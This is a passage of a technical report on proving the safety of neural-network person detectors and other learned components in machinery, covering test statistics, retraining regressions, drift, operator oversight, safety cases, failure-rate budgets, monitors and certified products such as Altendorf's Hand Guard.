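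Testing in simulation also assumes that the network misses the same people in simulation as in reality. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers should check whether their simulation tools suit the purpose, can reveal faults and have programs that work correctly, and how accurately the tools reproduce reality. To check accuracy, testers can run the same scenarios in the simulator and in the real zone and compare the results.

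Such a comparison is not accurate enough for level d. If the network gives the same answer in all 1,000 paired entries, the true share of disagreements could still be 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the permitted miss rate. The simulator may also lack something that nobody thought of, such as welding smoke. If smoke hides one person in 100,000 and the network misses all of them, the miss rate is ten times the limit, however many people the network detected in simulation.

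Simulation therefore gives good evidence about known situations, such as which angles of glare cause misses, but little about how often unknown situations occur. This is one reason the Bureau of Indian Standards text treats physical tests as a necessary complement.

### A standard for safety-related sensors

IEC TS 62998-1 is a technical specification for sensors that protect people from machines. Morikawa and Matsubara apply it to learned components. If L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D the number of demands per hour, the probability P of a safe output must satisfy

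P > 1 − L/D

This again allows one miss in a million for the danger zone. The specification also has fixed performance classes, and the one for SIL 3 allows 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ unsafe outputs per demand. At four demands per hour, this corresponds to the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour.

In the example by Morikawa and Matsubara, a network measures the distance to an object, and its errors follow a normal distribution. The developers could then estimate the standard deviation from a few thousand measurements, instead of three million, and calculate how often a large error occurs. If the standard deviation is 5 centimetres, only one measurement in a million is wrong by more than about 25 centimetres, so a safety margin of that size would be enough.

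This works only if the normal distribution still holds for errors so rare that the developers have never seen one. For a network, that is doubtful. If it misses a person in front of a wall, it reports the distance to the wall, and the error may be three metres. Such an error has a different cause from the usual inaccuracy of a few centimetres, so the size of the small errors doesn't indicate how often it occurs. The method is therefore better for assessing the accuracy of measurements than the detection of people.

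### Proof from earlier use

A component can also qualify through a long record of use, which standards call "proven in use". A thousand machines with one entry per hour each would collect three million entries in 125 days. But according to Morikawa and Matsubara, the program and the processor must stay exactly the same, and IEC 61508 requires a long record, for example a year or more. Each retraining restarts the count, so a manufacturer who keeps retraining the network never completes the required record.

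For this method, Ladkin and Littlewood also require that every failure is detected, which is hard to achieve for misses. If the detector overlooks a worker who walks out of the zone unhurt, probably nobody will report it. If people notice only one miss in ten, three million entries without a *reported* miss support a limit of one in 100,000, which is ten times too high for level d.

Ladkin and Littlewood also describe how software can fail in a new application despite a good record. In some programs, a certain combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode in which the safety function doesn't work. If this combination never occurred in earlier use but occurs occasionally in the new application, the record is misleading. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon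 stopped working properly.

### How closely tests must match operation

Every method so far depends on the test data resembling what the machine will encounter. The Bureau of Indian Standards text requires the two distributions to be "sufficiently similar", whereas Ladkin and Littlewood insist that they be identical. The similarity needed depends on the claimed miss rate. If a share s of entries in operation involves situations missing from the test, those entries can raise the miss rate by as much as s. One such entry in 100,000 hardly affects a miss rate of 1%, but it can raise a rate of one in a million to 11 in a million. At the miss rates that safety functions require, the two distributions must therefore be almost identical.

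Measured performance often drops in new surroundings. The traffic-sign network, for example, made about five times as many errors on Chinese signs. If a person detector just within the limit for level d had five times as many misses in a new factory, it would reach only level b. The drop can be much larger. The camera network did well on its test pictures but missed almost everybody in the kiwifruit orchard.

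Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a record from one city supports a claim about another. In their example, a car has covered 69 million miles without a fatality in the first city, just enough for the claim there. How many further miles it needs in the second city depends on how confident the assessor is that the second city is no more dangerous:

| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles without a fatality |
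|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the car needs more miles in the second city than in the first, because the assessor has strong prior confidence in the car's safety in the first city but can rely only on the comparison between the cities for the second. The same calculation applies to a new software version, including a retrained network. Even a slight doubt that retraining improved the network can therefore require a lot of new testing.

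### What field records show

A long driving record is good evidence about driverless cars as a whole. If a fleet drives 275 million miles without a fatality, the system of sensors, networks, conventional safety functions and brakes probably causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, at least on similar roads.

The car's record doesn't show how well its network detects pedestrians. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a separate laser scanner detects 99.9% of those. The car then misses one pedestrian in a million. It would also miss one in a million if the network missed one in 100,000 and the scanner detected only 90% of those. Pedestrians and other drivers also prevent many accidents by getting out of the way. A manufacturer who installs the same network above a danger zone therefore can't rely on the car's record.

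Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car's accident rate could be treated as constant because conventional safety subsystems may keep it low and steady while the car's learned parts continue to change. If so, the accident record is better evidence about those subsystems than about any version of the network. Zhao and colleagues also advise against basing safety claims on the trend in how often human drivers have to take over.

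A field record of the detector itself requires someone to log each of its decisions and independently establish the correct answer. Salako and Muhammad note that this can be difficult for a monitor that makes a car brake, because nobody can observe what would have happened without braking. They add that their examples do not yet convert a monitor's error rate into a hazard rate for the car.

This is easier at the danger zone, because the correct answer depends only on whether a person was there. The manufacturer could install the camera on machines that a light curtain already guards and run the network without letting it control anything (shadow mode). The light curtain registers every entry, including those the network misses, and nobody's safety depends on the network during the test. Somebody would still have to check the recordings in which only the light curtain reacted, because it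 also reacts to pallets.

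## Measures that depend on people and organisations

Non-technical measures rely on what people do rather than on a device. For example, running a network in shadow mode improves safety only if somebody reviews the recordings and acts on them. As with technical measures, some of these measures avoid errors and others control them.

| Measure | Type | Example at the danger zone |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | avoidance | annotators know that a pair of legs under a conveyor counts as a person |
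| Separation of roles | avoidance | the testers keep their pictures from the team that trains the network |
| Independent assessment | avoidance | an outsider reviews the test plan before the test |
| Documentation and version control | avoidance | every weights file has a record of the pictures behind it |
| Restricted conditions of use | control | nobody may enter in white overalls |
| Inspection and cleaning | control | somebody cleans the lens every morning |
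| Operator oversight | control | an operator presses the emergency stop |
| Incident reporting | control | a worker reports that the machine did not stop |
| Withdrawal from service | control | the customer switches the machine off until the manufacturer has fixed it |

Incident reporting belongs to both types, because a report also helps to keep the same error out of the next version.

### Keeping errors out

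The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends keeping test data independent of training data, if necessary by having a separate team or organisation do the testing. Otherwise the developers can gradually adapt the network to the test. A detector at the limit of one miss per million entries has a 5% chance of completing a test of three million entries without a miss. If the developers try 14 such versions, which fail on different entries, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The testers should therefore count the attempts or use new recordings for each one.

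IET recommends version control for data, third-party libraries and development tools as well as for the program. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of the safety software versions installed after sale, covering five years from each installation. After an accident, this log shows which network was running but not which images it was trained on, so the manufacturer needs a separate record linking each network version to its training images.

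The law sets few requirements for competence. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies that provide or use AI must help their staff understand it, but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. This duty does not apply to high-risk AI in machinery, to which only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply directly.

### Changing a network in service

A reported miss, drift, new work clothing, a different camera or a faster machine can all be reasons to retrain. If a worker reports that the machine did not stop for somebody in white overalls, the manufacturer could proceed as follows:

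1. Warn every customer who has this version, because all their machines share the weakness. Until there is a remedy, they keep white overalls out of the zone or stop using the machine.
2. Reproduce the miss from the recording and look for the cause. Repainting the white cabinet behind the worker may be a better remedy than retraining.
3. Collect many new pictures of the situation and reserve some for testing. A network that passes only on the reported picture may have memorised it.
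4. Retrain, and give new version numbers to the data, the labels, the training program and the weights.
5. Repeat the tests, and have somebody outside the development team approve the result.
6. Install the new version on a few machines first, at standstill, and keep the old one available. The Bureau of Indian Standards text advises planning from the start when an update is safe and how to recognise one that has failed.

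The tests in step 5 have to cover every dangerous scenario separately, all previously corrected misses, the response time and the decision threshold. They also have to cover robustness, because a new network can still classify a picture correctly but be easier to mislead than the old one, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. A monitor that checks the network's internal activity needs new limits, since the existing ones were set for the old network. The contactors and the safety controller need no new tests if their inputs have the same form as before.

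### Why fixing one miss can cause another

Correcting one error can cause others because all the training pictures affect the same weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this happens when a network learns additional categories. The categories crowd each other, and the correct answer's lead over the next best one shrinks. A slight shift can then turn a right answer into a wrong one.

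*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a measure for such regressions, the negative flip rate:

NFR = (test pictures that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all test pictures)

Ricci and colleagues measured the negative flip rate, the share of pictures that flip from right to wrong after an update, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday pictures. In one comparison, the update reduced the error rate on the original categories from 25.55% to 22.32%, but the negative flip rate was 6.14%. Out of 10,000 pictures, the new network corrected about 937 errors and made 614 new ones. The overall error rate reflects only the net reduction of 323 errors. In another comparison, the negative flip rate was 9.15% without countermeasures and about 6% with the method that Ricci and colleagues propose.

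Adding categories is a bigger change than adding pictures of white overalls to a person detector, but *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) also reports a high negative flip rate after simply retraining on old and new data together. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found such regressions in language models after even very small changes to training.

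Developers can try to repair a network by changing only a few weights. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes, using 10,186 pictures and running each of 66 settings ten times. Allowing fewer new errors reduced the number of old ones they could repair. When they ruled out new errors on both training and test pictures, they typically corrected the classification of one picture or none. Partly hidden cars were especially difficult because they can be hidden in so many ways. A detector that has to recognise people behind pallets may face the same difficulty.

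A negative flip rate of one in 100,000 entries to the danger zone would already be ten times the permitted miss rate. It may be safer to leave the old network unchanged, add a second one trained on white overalls, and stop the machine when either detects a person. The machine then still stops for everybody the old network detects. Each added network causes more false stops and needs more computing, so this works for a few repairs but not for dozens.

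### Noticing slow drift

Counting misses reveals drift too slowly. Even if the miss rate rose a hundredfold, from one in a million entries to one in 10,000, the first miss would occur after about 14 months on average at one entry per hour.

A regular check with a fixed reference can reveal a change earlier. The Machinery Regulation requires designers to let users test the safety functions where applicable. Once a week, with the dangerous movement disabled, a technician could walk through the zone in the same grey overalls and record the network's score. If the scores normally vary by about 0.03, a single drop of 0.05 may be chance. The average of four weekly scores varies by only 0.015, so if it drops by 0.05, there is good reason to inspect the lens, the lighting and the camera settings. The manufacturer should also specify in advance the drop at which the machine has to stop, because there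 will be pressure to keep production running when the drop occurs.

Replacing a weak lamp is often better than retraining the model, because it restores the tested conditions without changing the weights. Retraining makes more sense when the change is permanent, such as new work clothing for the whole factory.

The weekly walk cannot reveal concept drift because the pictures and scores stay the same, for example when somebody increases the machine's speed. The remedy is a rule that people must ask the person responsible for the safety function before changing the speed, the layout or the work clothing.

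### Reporting misses and withdrawing machines

Suppose a network misses a person once in 100,000 entries, and people notice and report one miss in ten. With one entry per hour, a single machine would produce a report about every 114 years, and a fleet of a thousand about every six weeks. Reports are therefore far more useful to a manufacturer who collects them from all customers than to any one customer. The reports have to include cases where nobody was hurt, since these are probably the great majority.

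The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends using reported incidents to extend the test scenarios. Under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a machine does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if the machine endangers people. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must carry over rules from the AI Act, including those on reporting serious incidents. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says, more cautiously, that the effect will depend on what the Commission's new rules contain.

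### Can an operator catch the network's errors?

A manufacturer might argue that the network's misses are acceptable because an operator can stop the machine. This argument has three premises:

1. The operator can see that the network has missed somebody.
2. The operator is watching at that moment.
3. There is enough time to stop the machine.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) adds a further condition, that the operator interprets the signs correctly.

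If the AI component fails to detect a person in the danger zone, the machine keeps running as if the zone were empty, with no sign that anything is wrong. A screen that draws a box around every detected person would help operators notice anyone the component had missed. But people do not always look for the evidence they need. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same in every task, although their success at finding defects varied substantially. This evidence is only indirect, because supervising software agents differs from watching a machine.

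The second premise becomes less plausible as the network improves. If the detector misses one person in 10,000 entries, an operator would have to watch for about six working years to see one miss. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes research in which people overlooked more failures of an automated system when it was more reliable, and notes that passive monitoring can cause boredom. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), US investigators found that such complacency was a major factor in a fatal collision between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian.

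Even attentive people often accept wrong advice. In an experiment in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid recommended manoeuvres to the left or right, and eight of its recommendations were wrong. Participants followed 56.6% of the wrong recommendations and 75.3% of the correct ones. Making the aid more transparent did not significantly change how often they followed wrong advice (60.6% with transparency, 51.3% without), although with fewer than 60 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. If an operator similarly caught 43% of the detector's misses, the rate would fall from 100 to 57 misses per million entries, still far above the limit for performance level d. The participants also had to make a decision each time, which probably kept them more alert than an operator who sees nothing go wrong for years.

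People may be more careful after a recent failure, but perhaps not for long. In a driving experiment with 20 participants per group, *How Can I Trust You?* found that trust in the automation fell after it failed, but was already rising significantly again ten seconds after the end of the second failure. An operator who trusts the machine has less reason to watch it, although trust is not the same as attention.

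The third premise fails at the danger zone even if the operator is perfectly attentive. During five missed frames and the stop itself, a person at walking speed covers 88 of the 90 centimetres to the moving parts. The remaining 2 centimetres leave the operator about a hundredth of a second to react. An operator who instead pressed the button whenever anybody entered would be doing the detector's job, and would hardly be fast enough.

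Intervening can also create risks. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a driver who does not know about black ice takes control from an automated car because it seems to be driving too carefully.

Oversight is much more useful before a restart, when the operator has a definite question to answer, needs to concentrate only briefly, and can take as long as necessary. The Machinery Regulation requires either that operators can check from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or that the controls prevent a start while somebody is there. If the network also checks the zone, the operator should look before seeing its result, so that a wrong "empty" result does not influence the decision.

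### Why the law ranks warnings last

The Machinery Regulation makes the usual order of priority binding, with information for users last. Unlike a guard, a warning works only if each person reads, understands and follows it every time.

In the earlier example, the network missed workers in front of the white cabinet ten times as often as level d allows, so the ban on white overalls would have to prevent nine out of ten such entries. It might do so for years and then fail when a painting contractor who has never heard of it sends in a crew for a day. Repainting the cabinet could protect the crew too, but the developers would have to test the network with the new background.

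Other parts of the regulation follow the same reasoning. Foreseeable human errors must not lead to hazardous situations, and emergency stops may back up other protective measures but not replace them. Designers also have to avoid monitoring tasks that require lengthy concentration. This requirement is hard to reconcile with asking somebody to watch for a miss that occurs once in six years.

### When assistance makes people less watchful

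An assistance function can weaken the existing protection if people change their behaviour in response. Zilz (2025) gives several examples in *Assistenzsysteme & KI*, a presentation for machine designers. Forklift drivers who rely on person detection drive faster, take tighter turns and pay less attention. Press operators with safety systems moved their hands faster and spent less time checking the danger zone. Zilz also cites a 2007 study by Itoh, Sakami and Tanaka, in which more automation left the number of accidents unchanged but introduced new causes. Systems that intervened changed people's behaviour more than systems that only warned.

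*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes the case for assistance. It argues that an AI adviser's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses of attention, so even an imperfect adviser makes the whole system safer, unless people defer to it uncritically. The wheel loader described earlier shows how much depends on that exception. If the driver skips the mirrors in a share s of cases, the probability that a person goes unnoticed is

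camera's miss rate × [s + (1 − s) × driver's miss rate when checking]

For a driver who overlooks one person in 1,000 when checking, the camera stops being a benefit at these points:

| People the camera misses | Mirror checks the driver can skip before the benefit is gone |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | about 1 in 50 |
| 1 in 200 | about 1 in 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | all |

A driver with a better camera can skip more checks without adding risk, but also has more reason to rely on the camera. If the camera's miss rate falls to a tenth of what it was and the driver skips ten times as many checks, the risk stays about the same.

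The usual remedies have uncertain effects. Beckers recommends telling users clearly what the AI cannot do, partly because publicity about AI can raise their expectations. This is sensible, but the experiment with the transparent aid gives little reason to expect a large effect. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* warns that training may not be enough, and that car drivers can cheat attention checks by placing objects on the steering wheel.

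Manufacturers can measure the effect by recording how often drivers check the mirrors before the camera is installed and again some months later, when its novelty has worn off. If 150 independent observations include no skipped check, the true share of skipped checks is below one in 50 with 95% confidence, provided the drivers behave as they would unobserved. If the share is above the break-even point, the loader is more dangerous with the camera than without it. The manufacturer then has to remove the camera or provide protection that does not depend on the driver's attention.

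## Combining the measures into one safety argument

The measures described so far give the manufacturer test results, hardware failure rates, maintenance plans and rules for users. An assessor still has to judge whether these together make the machine safe. A safety case is the manufacturer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is acceptably safe in a stated use.

### Claims, reasoning steps, assumptions and evidence

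Wolny and colleagues describe a safety case as a tree with the claim that the machine is safe at the top. A reasoning step links each claim to the sub-claims below it, which together imply it, sometimes only under stated assumptions. The lowest claims depend directly on evidence. If the network at the danger zone works alone, one branch might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | the safety function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours |
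| Reasoning step | this follows if hardware failures and missed people together stay below that rate |
| Sub-claim | the hardware fails dangerously less than once in two million hours |
| Sub-claim | the network misses fewer than one person in two million entries |
| Assumption | people enter the zone no more than once an hour |
| Evidence for the network | six million independent test entries without a miss |

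Writing down the assumption shows how a change in production affects the argument. If people start to enter three times an hour, the network alone may miss up to 1.5 people per million hours. The top-level claim then no longer follows, even though both sub-claims are still true.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that manufacturers build their safety cases from those of their suppliers. Each supplier offers guarantees that hold if its demands are met. For example, a camera supplier might guarantee a miss rate provided that the zone is bright enough, and a lamp supplier might guarantee that brightness. A demand that no component can meet, such as keeping white overalls out of the zone, becomes a restriction on use.

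### AMLAS and the word "sufficient"

A popular method for learned components is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. It combines a development process with argument templates that developers fill in at each of six stages.

| Stage | What the developers argue about the camera |
|---|---|
| Scoping | the network's task is to stop the machine when a person is in the zone |
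| Safety requirements | a stated limit on consecutive missed frames is strict enough for this task |
| Data management | the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough |
| Model learning | the trained network meets the requirements on the development data |
| Model verification | it also meets them on separate test data |
| Model deployment | it still meets them with the real camera and computer in the machine |

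Wolny and colleagues report that Kläs and colleagues ran into a problem when they applied AMLAS. The argument splits a claim about sufficient safety into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct network, but what is sufficient for one depends on the other. Nobody can therefore check the two branches separately, although allowing such separate checks is the main purpose of structuring the argument as a tree.

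Suppose one team accepts a test set in which one person in 10,000 has no label. Another team runs the network on three million entries, finds no misses and accepts the network. The network may have missed every unlabelled person without anybody counting those misses, even though both decisions look reasonable. Its true miss rate could therefore be one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit for performance level d.

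The objection concerns the structure of the argument, since developers need good data and separate tests whatever method they use. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs and colleagues propose replacing the vague sub-claims with numbers. Their structure combines test results with the quality of the test data, compliance with the operating domain and evidence from operation. A much simplified version for a target of one miss in 10,000 entries might use three upper bounds:

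| Source of misses | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Misses that the test could have revealed | 1 in 30,000 |
| People without a label in the test data | 1 in 50,000 |
| Entries outside the operating domain that nobody notices | 1 in 50,000 |
| Sum | about 1 in 13,600 |

The sum is below the target. If the labels turn out to be worse, with one person in 20,000 missing, the sum rises just above the target. The developers can then correct the labels or extend the test from 90,000 to 100,000 entries. Adding the bounds doesn't assume that the problems are independent, because if two of them affect the same entry, the sum is merely too high. But if each bound has a confidence of 95%, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%.

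The weakest figure is probably the share of cases outside the operating domain that go unnoticed, because the developers can't count these cases directly and have to estimate them. Stating the estimate as a number at least lets an assessor challenge it.

### Evidence for safety cases in machinery

Wolny and colleagues favour safety cases for AI in machinery, and their literature review gave them the impression that safety researchers agree on the method. They concede that the empirical evidence for its value is weak, as it is for many software engineering methods, because convincing experiments are laborious and expensive. That difficulty explains the lack of evidence but doesn't make up for it. Adler, who co-wrote the review, also worked on the alternative to AMLAS, so the review is not an outsider's view of that dispute.

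Manufacturers also have few examples to follow. The safety case is a core concept in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, but ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 do not cover it. In 2025 Wolny and colleagues found no detailed published safety case for AI in machinery.

*Functional safety approval of an AI-based person-detecting safety product* (Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson, 2026) is a small, more recent example. This bachelor thesis develops a network that recognises who may enter a restricted industrial area. It includes a risk assessment, data requirements and an assurance argument, based on machinery standards and the automotive specification. The best version of the network reached 97% accuracy with a small group of people in an unchanging environment.

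The thesis shows how the documents fit together, but the network is far less reliable than a safety function needs to be. Even if only a tenth of its errors opened the gate to an unauthorised person, this would happen in three of every 1,000 decisions. At one decision per hour, that is 3,000 times the limit for level d. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson call their work conceptual and ask for more data and wider testing.

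In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) work on a task closer to the danger zone. According to Fraunhofer IKS's project page, *Safety Net*, the team applies the ISO/PAS 8800 development cycle to cameras in factories and warehouses, repeatedly refining the safety requirements, data and tests.

### Dividing the permitted failure rate

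The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends deriving a learned component's allowable failure rate from the target for the whole system. For the danger zone, the limit for level d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. The Siemens safety controller uses 0.5% of this limit and its two contactors about 0.15%. Suppose hardware failures in the camera and its computer use another 20%.

| | Network alone | Network with monitor and backup stop | Conventional sensor, network only assists |
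|---|---|---|---|
| Controller and contactors | 0.65% | 0.65% | 0.65% |
| Sensor hardware | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Left for missed people | 79% | 79% | no share needed |
| Requirement for the network | fewer than 1 miss in 1.26 million entries | fewer than 1 in 126,000, if the monitor catches 90% | none |
| Does the calculation assume independence? | no | only if the coverage comes from other data than the network's own misses | no |

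If the network works alone, its developers need about 3.8 million independent test entries without a miss for 95% confidence.

A monitor relaxes the requirement because only the misses it fails to catch are dangerous:

network's miss rate × (1 − coverage) < 0.79 × 10⁻⁶

This multiplication is correct if the developers measured the coverage on this network's misses. If they measured it on people in general, they are assuming that the monitor finds the people the network misses as reliably as it finds everyone else. In the earlier example, the monitor recognises 99% of all people but only 60% of those the network misses, so this assumption makes dangerous misses look 40 times rarer than they are.

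Proving that the monitor catches 90% of the network's misses requires 29 misses. A network that misses one person in 126,000 needs about 3.7 million entries to produce that many, almost as many as it takes to test the network alone. The monitor therefore makes the machine safer, but proving that safety is not much easier unless testers can provoke realistic misses. The controller also has to stop the machine if the monitor breaks down, because the network's misses would then go undetected.

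The proof is much simpler if a conventional sensor performs the safety function. The 15% in the table comes from an ultrasonic sensor rated for level d. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* gives the sensor's rate of dangerous failures as below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With this sensor, the complete chain uses about 16% of the limit, and the calculation doesn't include the network's misses.

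The drawback is that a simple presence sensor also stops the machine for every pallet. If the manufacturer lets the network cancel the stop whenever it recognises a pallet, the machine will keep running when the network mistakes a crouching worker for one. Stopping the machine then again depends on the network alone, which again must make no more than one such mistake in 1.26 million entries. The network counts as an assistance function only if it can add a warning or a stop but never remove one.

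Sometimes no division of the failure rate works. Burton expects that for many applications, developers won't be able to make a convincing safety argument unless they restrict the operating conditions or accept that the function will be available less often.

### Should effort go into the architecture or the network?

TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, favours an architecture that can tolerate a failure over "improving AI quality only". It lists a backup function, a supervisor that enforces limits, and redundancy, and states that one of these can be enough. Better training complements such an architecture. Yang and Wang go further and call it futile to aim for perfect validation of a network before use, and they want engineers to control the whole system's behaviour during operation instead.

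The main reason for this preference is that engineers can verify a simple backup or supervisor with established methods, and retraining the network doesn't invalidate that verification.

The opposing argument is that no architecture can restore information that the network failed to perceive. Suppose picture I₁ shows an empty zone and I₂ a crouching worker, and the network F gives both the same score. For any monitor M that receives only the network's output,

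M(F(I₁)) = M(F(I₂))

The monitor has to stop the machine in both cases or in neither. A more sophisticated monitor doesn't help, because the difference between the two pictures has already been lost. Yang and Wang's monitor missed the two failures because of such a loss. Its rule relied on the detector's wrong classification of the pedestrian.

This argument is correct for anything that depends entirely on the network's output. It doesn't apply to a light curtain or a second camera, which obtain their own information about the zone. So the disagreement is largely about whether the added part observes the scene itself. If a conventional part does this, the architecture can protect people whom the network misses. If the added part also has to tell people from pallets, it probably needs a learned component too, and the quality of that component matters again.

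TR 5469 objects to improving only the AI, so it allows both kinds of effort. The benefit of better training depends on which misses it removes. For example, if a network misses 100 people per million entries and its monitor catches 90 of those misses, 10 remain undetected.

| Result of retraining | Network's misses | Caught by the monitor | Dangerous misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 100 | 90 | 10 |
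| Removes 50 misses that the monitor already caught | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Removes 5 misses that the monitor did not catch | 95 | 90 | 5 |

Removing 50 of the network's misses does not make the system safer if the monitor already catches them, while removing five that the monitor also misses can halve the danger. A score for the network alone would improve more in the first case, so developers who use both should collect and study the cases in which both fail.

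### A battery estimator with a safety monitor

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) works through an example of an architecture with a monitor. A neural network estimates how full a car battery is from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor checks the voltage and temperature and can block the network's output.

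This divides the work between two standards. Skoglund and colleagues apply ISO 26262 to the monitor and the other conventional parts, and ISO/PAS 8800 to the network. They point out that the monitor must be able to intervene for every type of network failure, or part of the responsibility for safety remains with the network. In their analysis some does remain, including responsibility for failures in which a signal sticks at a plausible value.

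To see how the network reacts to faulty inputs, they fixed one bit of an input at 0 or 1 for a whole discharge of the battery and compared the resulting estimates with those from undisturbed inputs. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits in each input. Voltage faults caused the largest estimation errors, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. But fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other inputs, so the size of an input error did not predict its effect on the estimate.

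One voltage fault had a significant effect only once the battery was below about 44% charge. The program scales each input to a value between 0 and 1, and the fault holds one bit of the scaled voltage at 1. That bit is already 1 for values from 0.5 upwards, so the fault changes nothing at first. When the scaled voltage falls to 0.4, the fault turns it into 1.6. A self-test with a full battery would therefore not reveal the fault.

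The experiment is good evidence that the network needs protection from faulty inputs, but it doesn't show that the proposed monitor provides it, because Skoglund and colleagues left the monitor's evaluation for future work. Since the monitor also uses the voltage, a defective voltage sensor could cause errors in both the network and the monitor, which would be a common-cause failure. The network's training data also covered only six discharge cycles, so a complete safety case would need much more data.

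### What certificates for AI safety devices cover

The best-documented certified example in machinery is Hand Guard, a system for table saws from the German manufacturer Altendorf. Two cameras monitor the area around the blade, and a learned component detects hands. If a hand comes too close, the saw lowers the blade beneath the table within a fraction of a second. IFA (2024) tested the detection with different skin colours, dirt, tattoos, lighting and hand positions. At every start, the blade can turn only after the system has recognised both of the operator's hands.

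The insurers for the wood and metal trades certified the whole machine in May 2022. According to BG BAU's *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen*, a document from the construction industry's accident insurer, the type examination covered three points:

- the reliability of hand detection
- a control system that meets the required performance level c
- suitability for hand speeds of up to 2 metres per second

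Altendorf (2022) gives the same conditions and describes the detection reliability only as "appropriate", without a figure, so level c should not be read as a limit on how often the network misses a hand. IFA classified Hand Guard as an assistance system, not a protective device, so the ordinary blade guard remains mandatory. To count as a protective device, the system would have needed proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, and IFA considers such proof impossible for machine learning.

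IFA's condition sounds stricter than level c, but it makes sense as a demand for the kind of guarantee that a conventional device gives. Level c permits up to three dangerous failures per million hours, and in a conventional device these are mostly hardware breakdowns. An intact light curtain detects every object above a specified size in its field, whereas a neural network may still miss a hand when its hardware is intact. An assessor who accepts a statistical proof could set a limit on misses instead.

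BG BAU also regards a trial with 50 machines over 15 months as proof that the system is effective and reliable. If each saw ran for 1,000 hours a year, the trial covered 62,500 hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would show with 95% confidence only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 16 times the limit for level c. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the system works in daily use than that it misses rarely enough for a safety function.

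The product has changed since then. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2026) reports that machines delivered since August 2025 have an expanded AI database, which reduces unnecessary activations, and that their users can temporarily disable the function for certain tasks. Results from the older version don't show how often the new one misses a hand.

Invanta, a manufacturer of industrial cameras, has gone beyond assistance functions. Its *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announces that NeuraSafe, an AI-based camera sensor that detects people near machines, is certified to SIL 1 under EN 61508, the European edition of IEC 61508. SIL 1 allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the upper limit for level d. At one entry per hour, a test of about 300,000 entries without a miss could support this limit, which is far more practicable than the three million needed for level d. However, the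 announcement omits the certifier, the failure rate and whether the assessment counted missed people as dangerous failures. A buyer should ask for the certificate and its conditions before using the sensor in place of a conventional one.

Even DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026) doesn't set an hourly failure rate. It requires a warning every time a test person stands or kneels in at least 20 unobstructed positions and stands in at least 10 partly hidden ones. Testers repeat each position with and without high-visibility clothing, which makes at least 60 tests. If these tests were independent and typical of real use, passing all 60 would show only that the detector misses fewer than about one person in 20. The tests also exclude heavy rain, dust and fog, and don't require anyone to lie on the ground. A pass is useful evidence for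 one branch of a safety case, but a manufacturer needs much more before relying on a network alone for a safety function.
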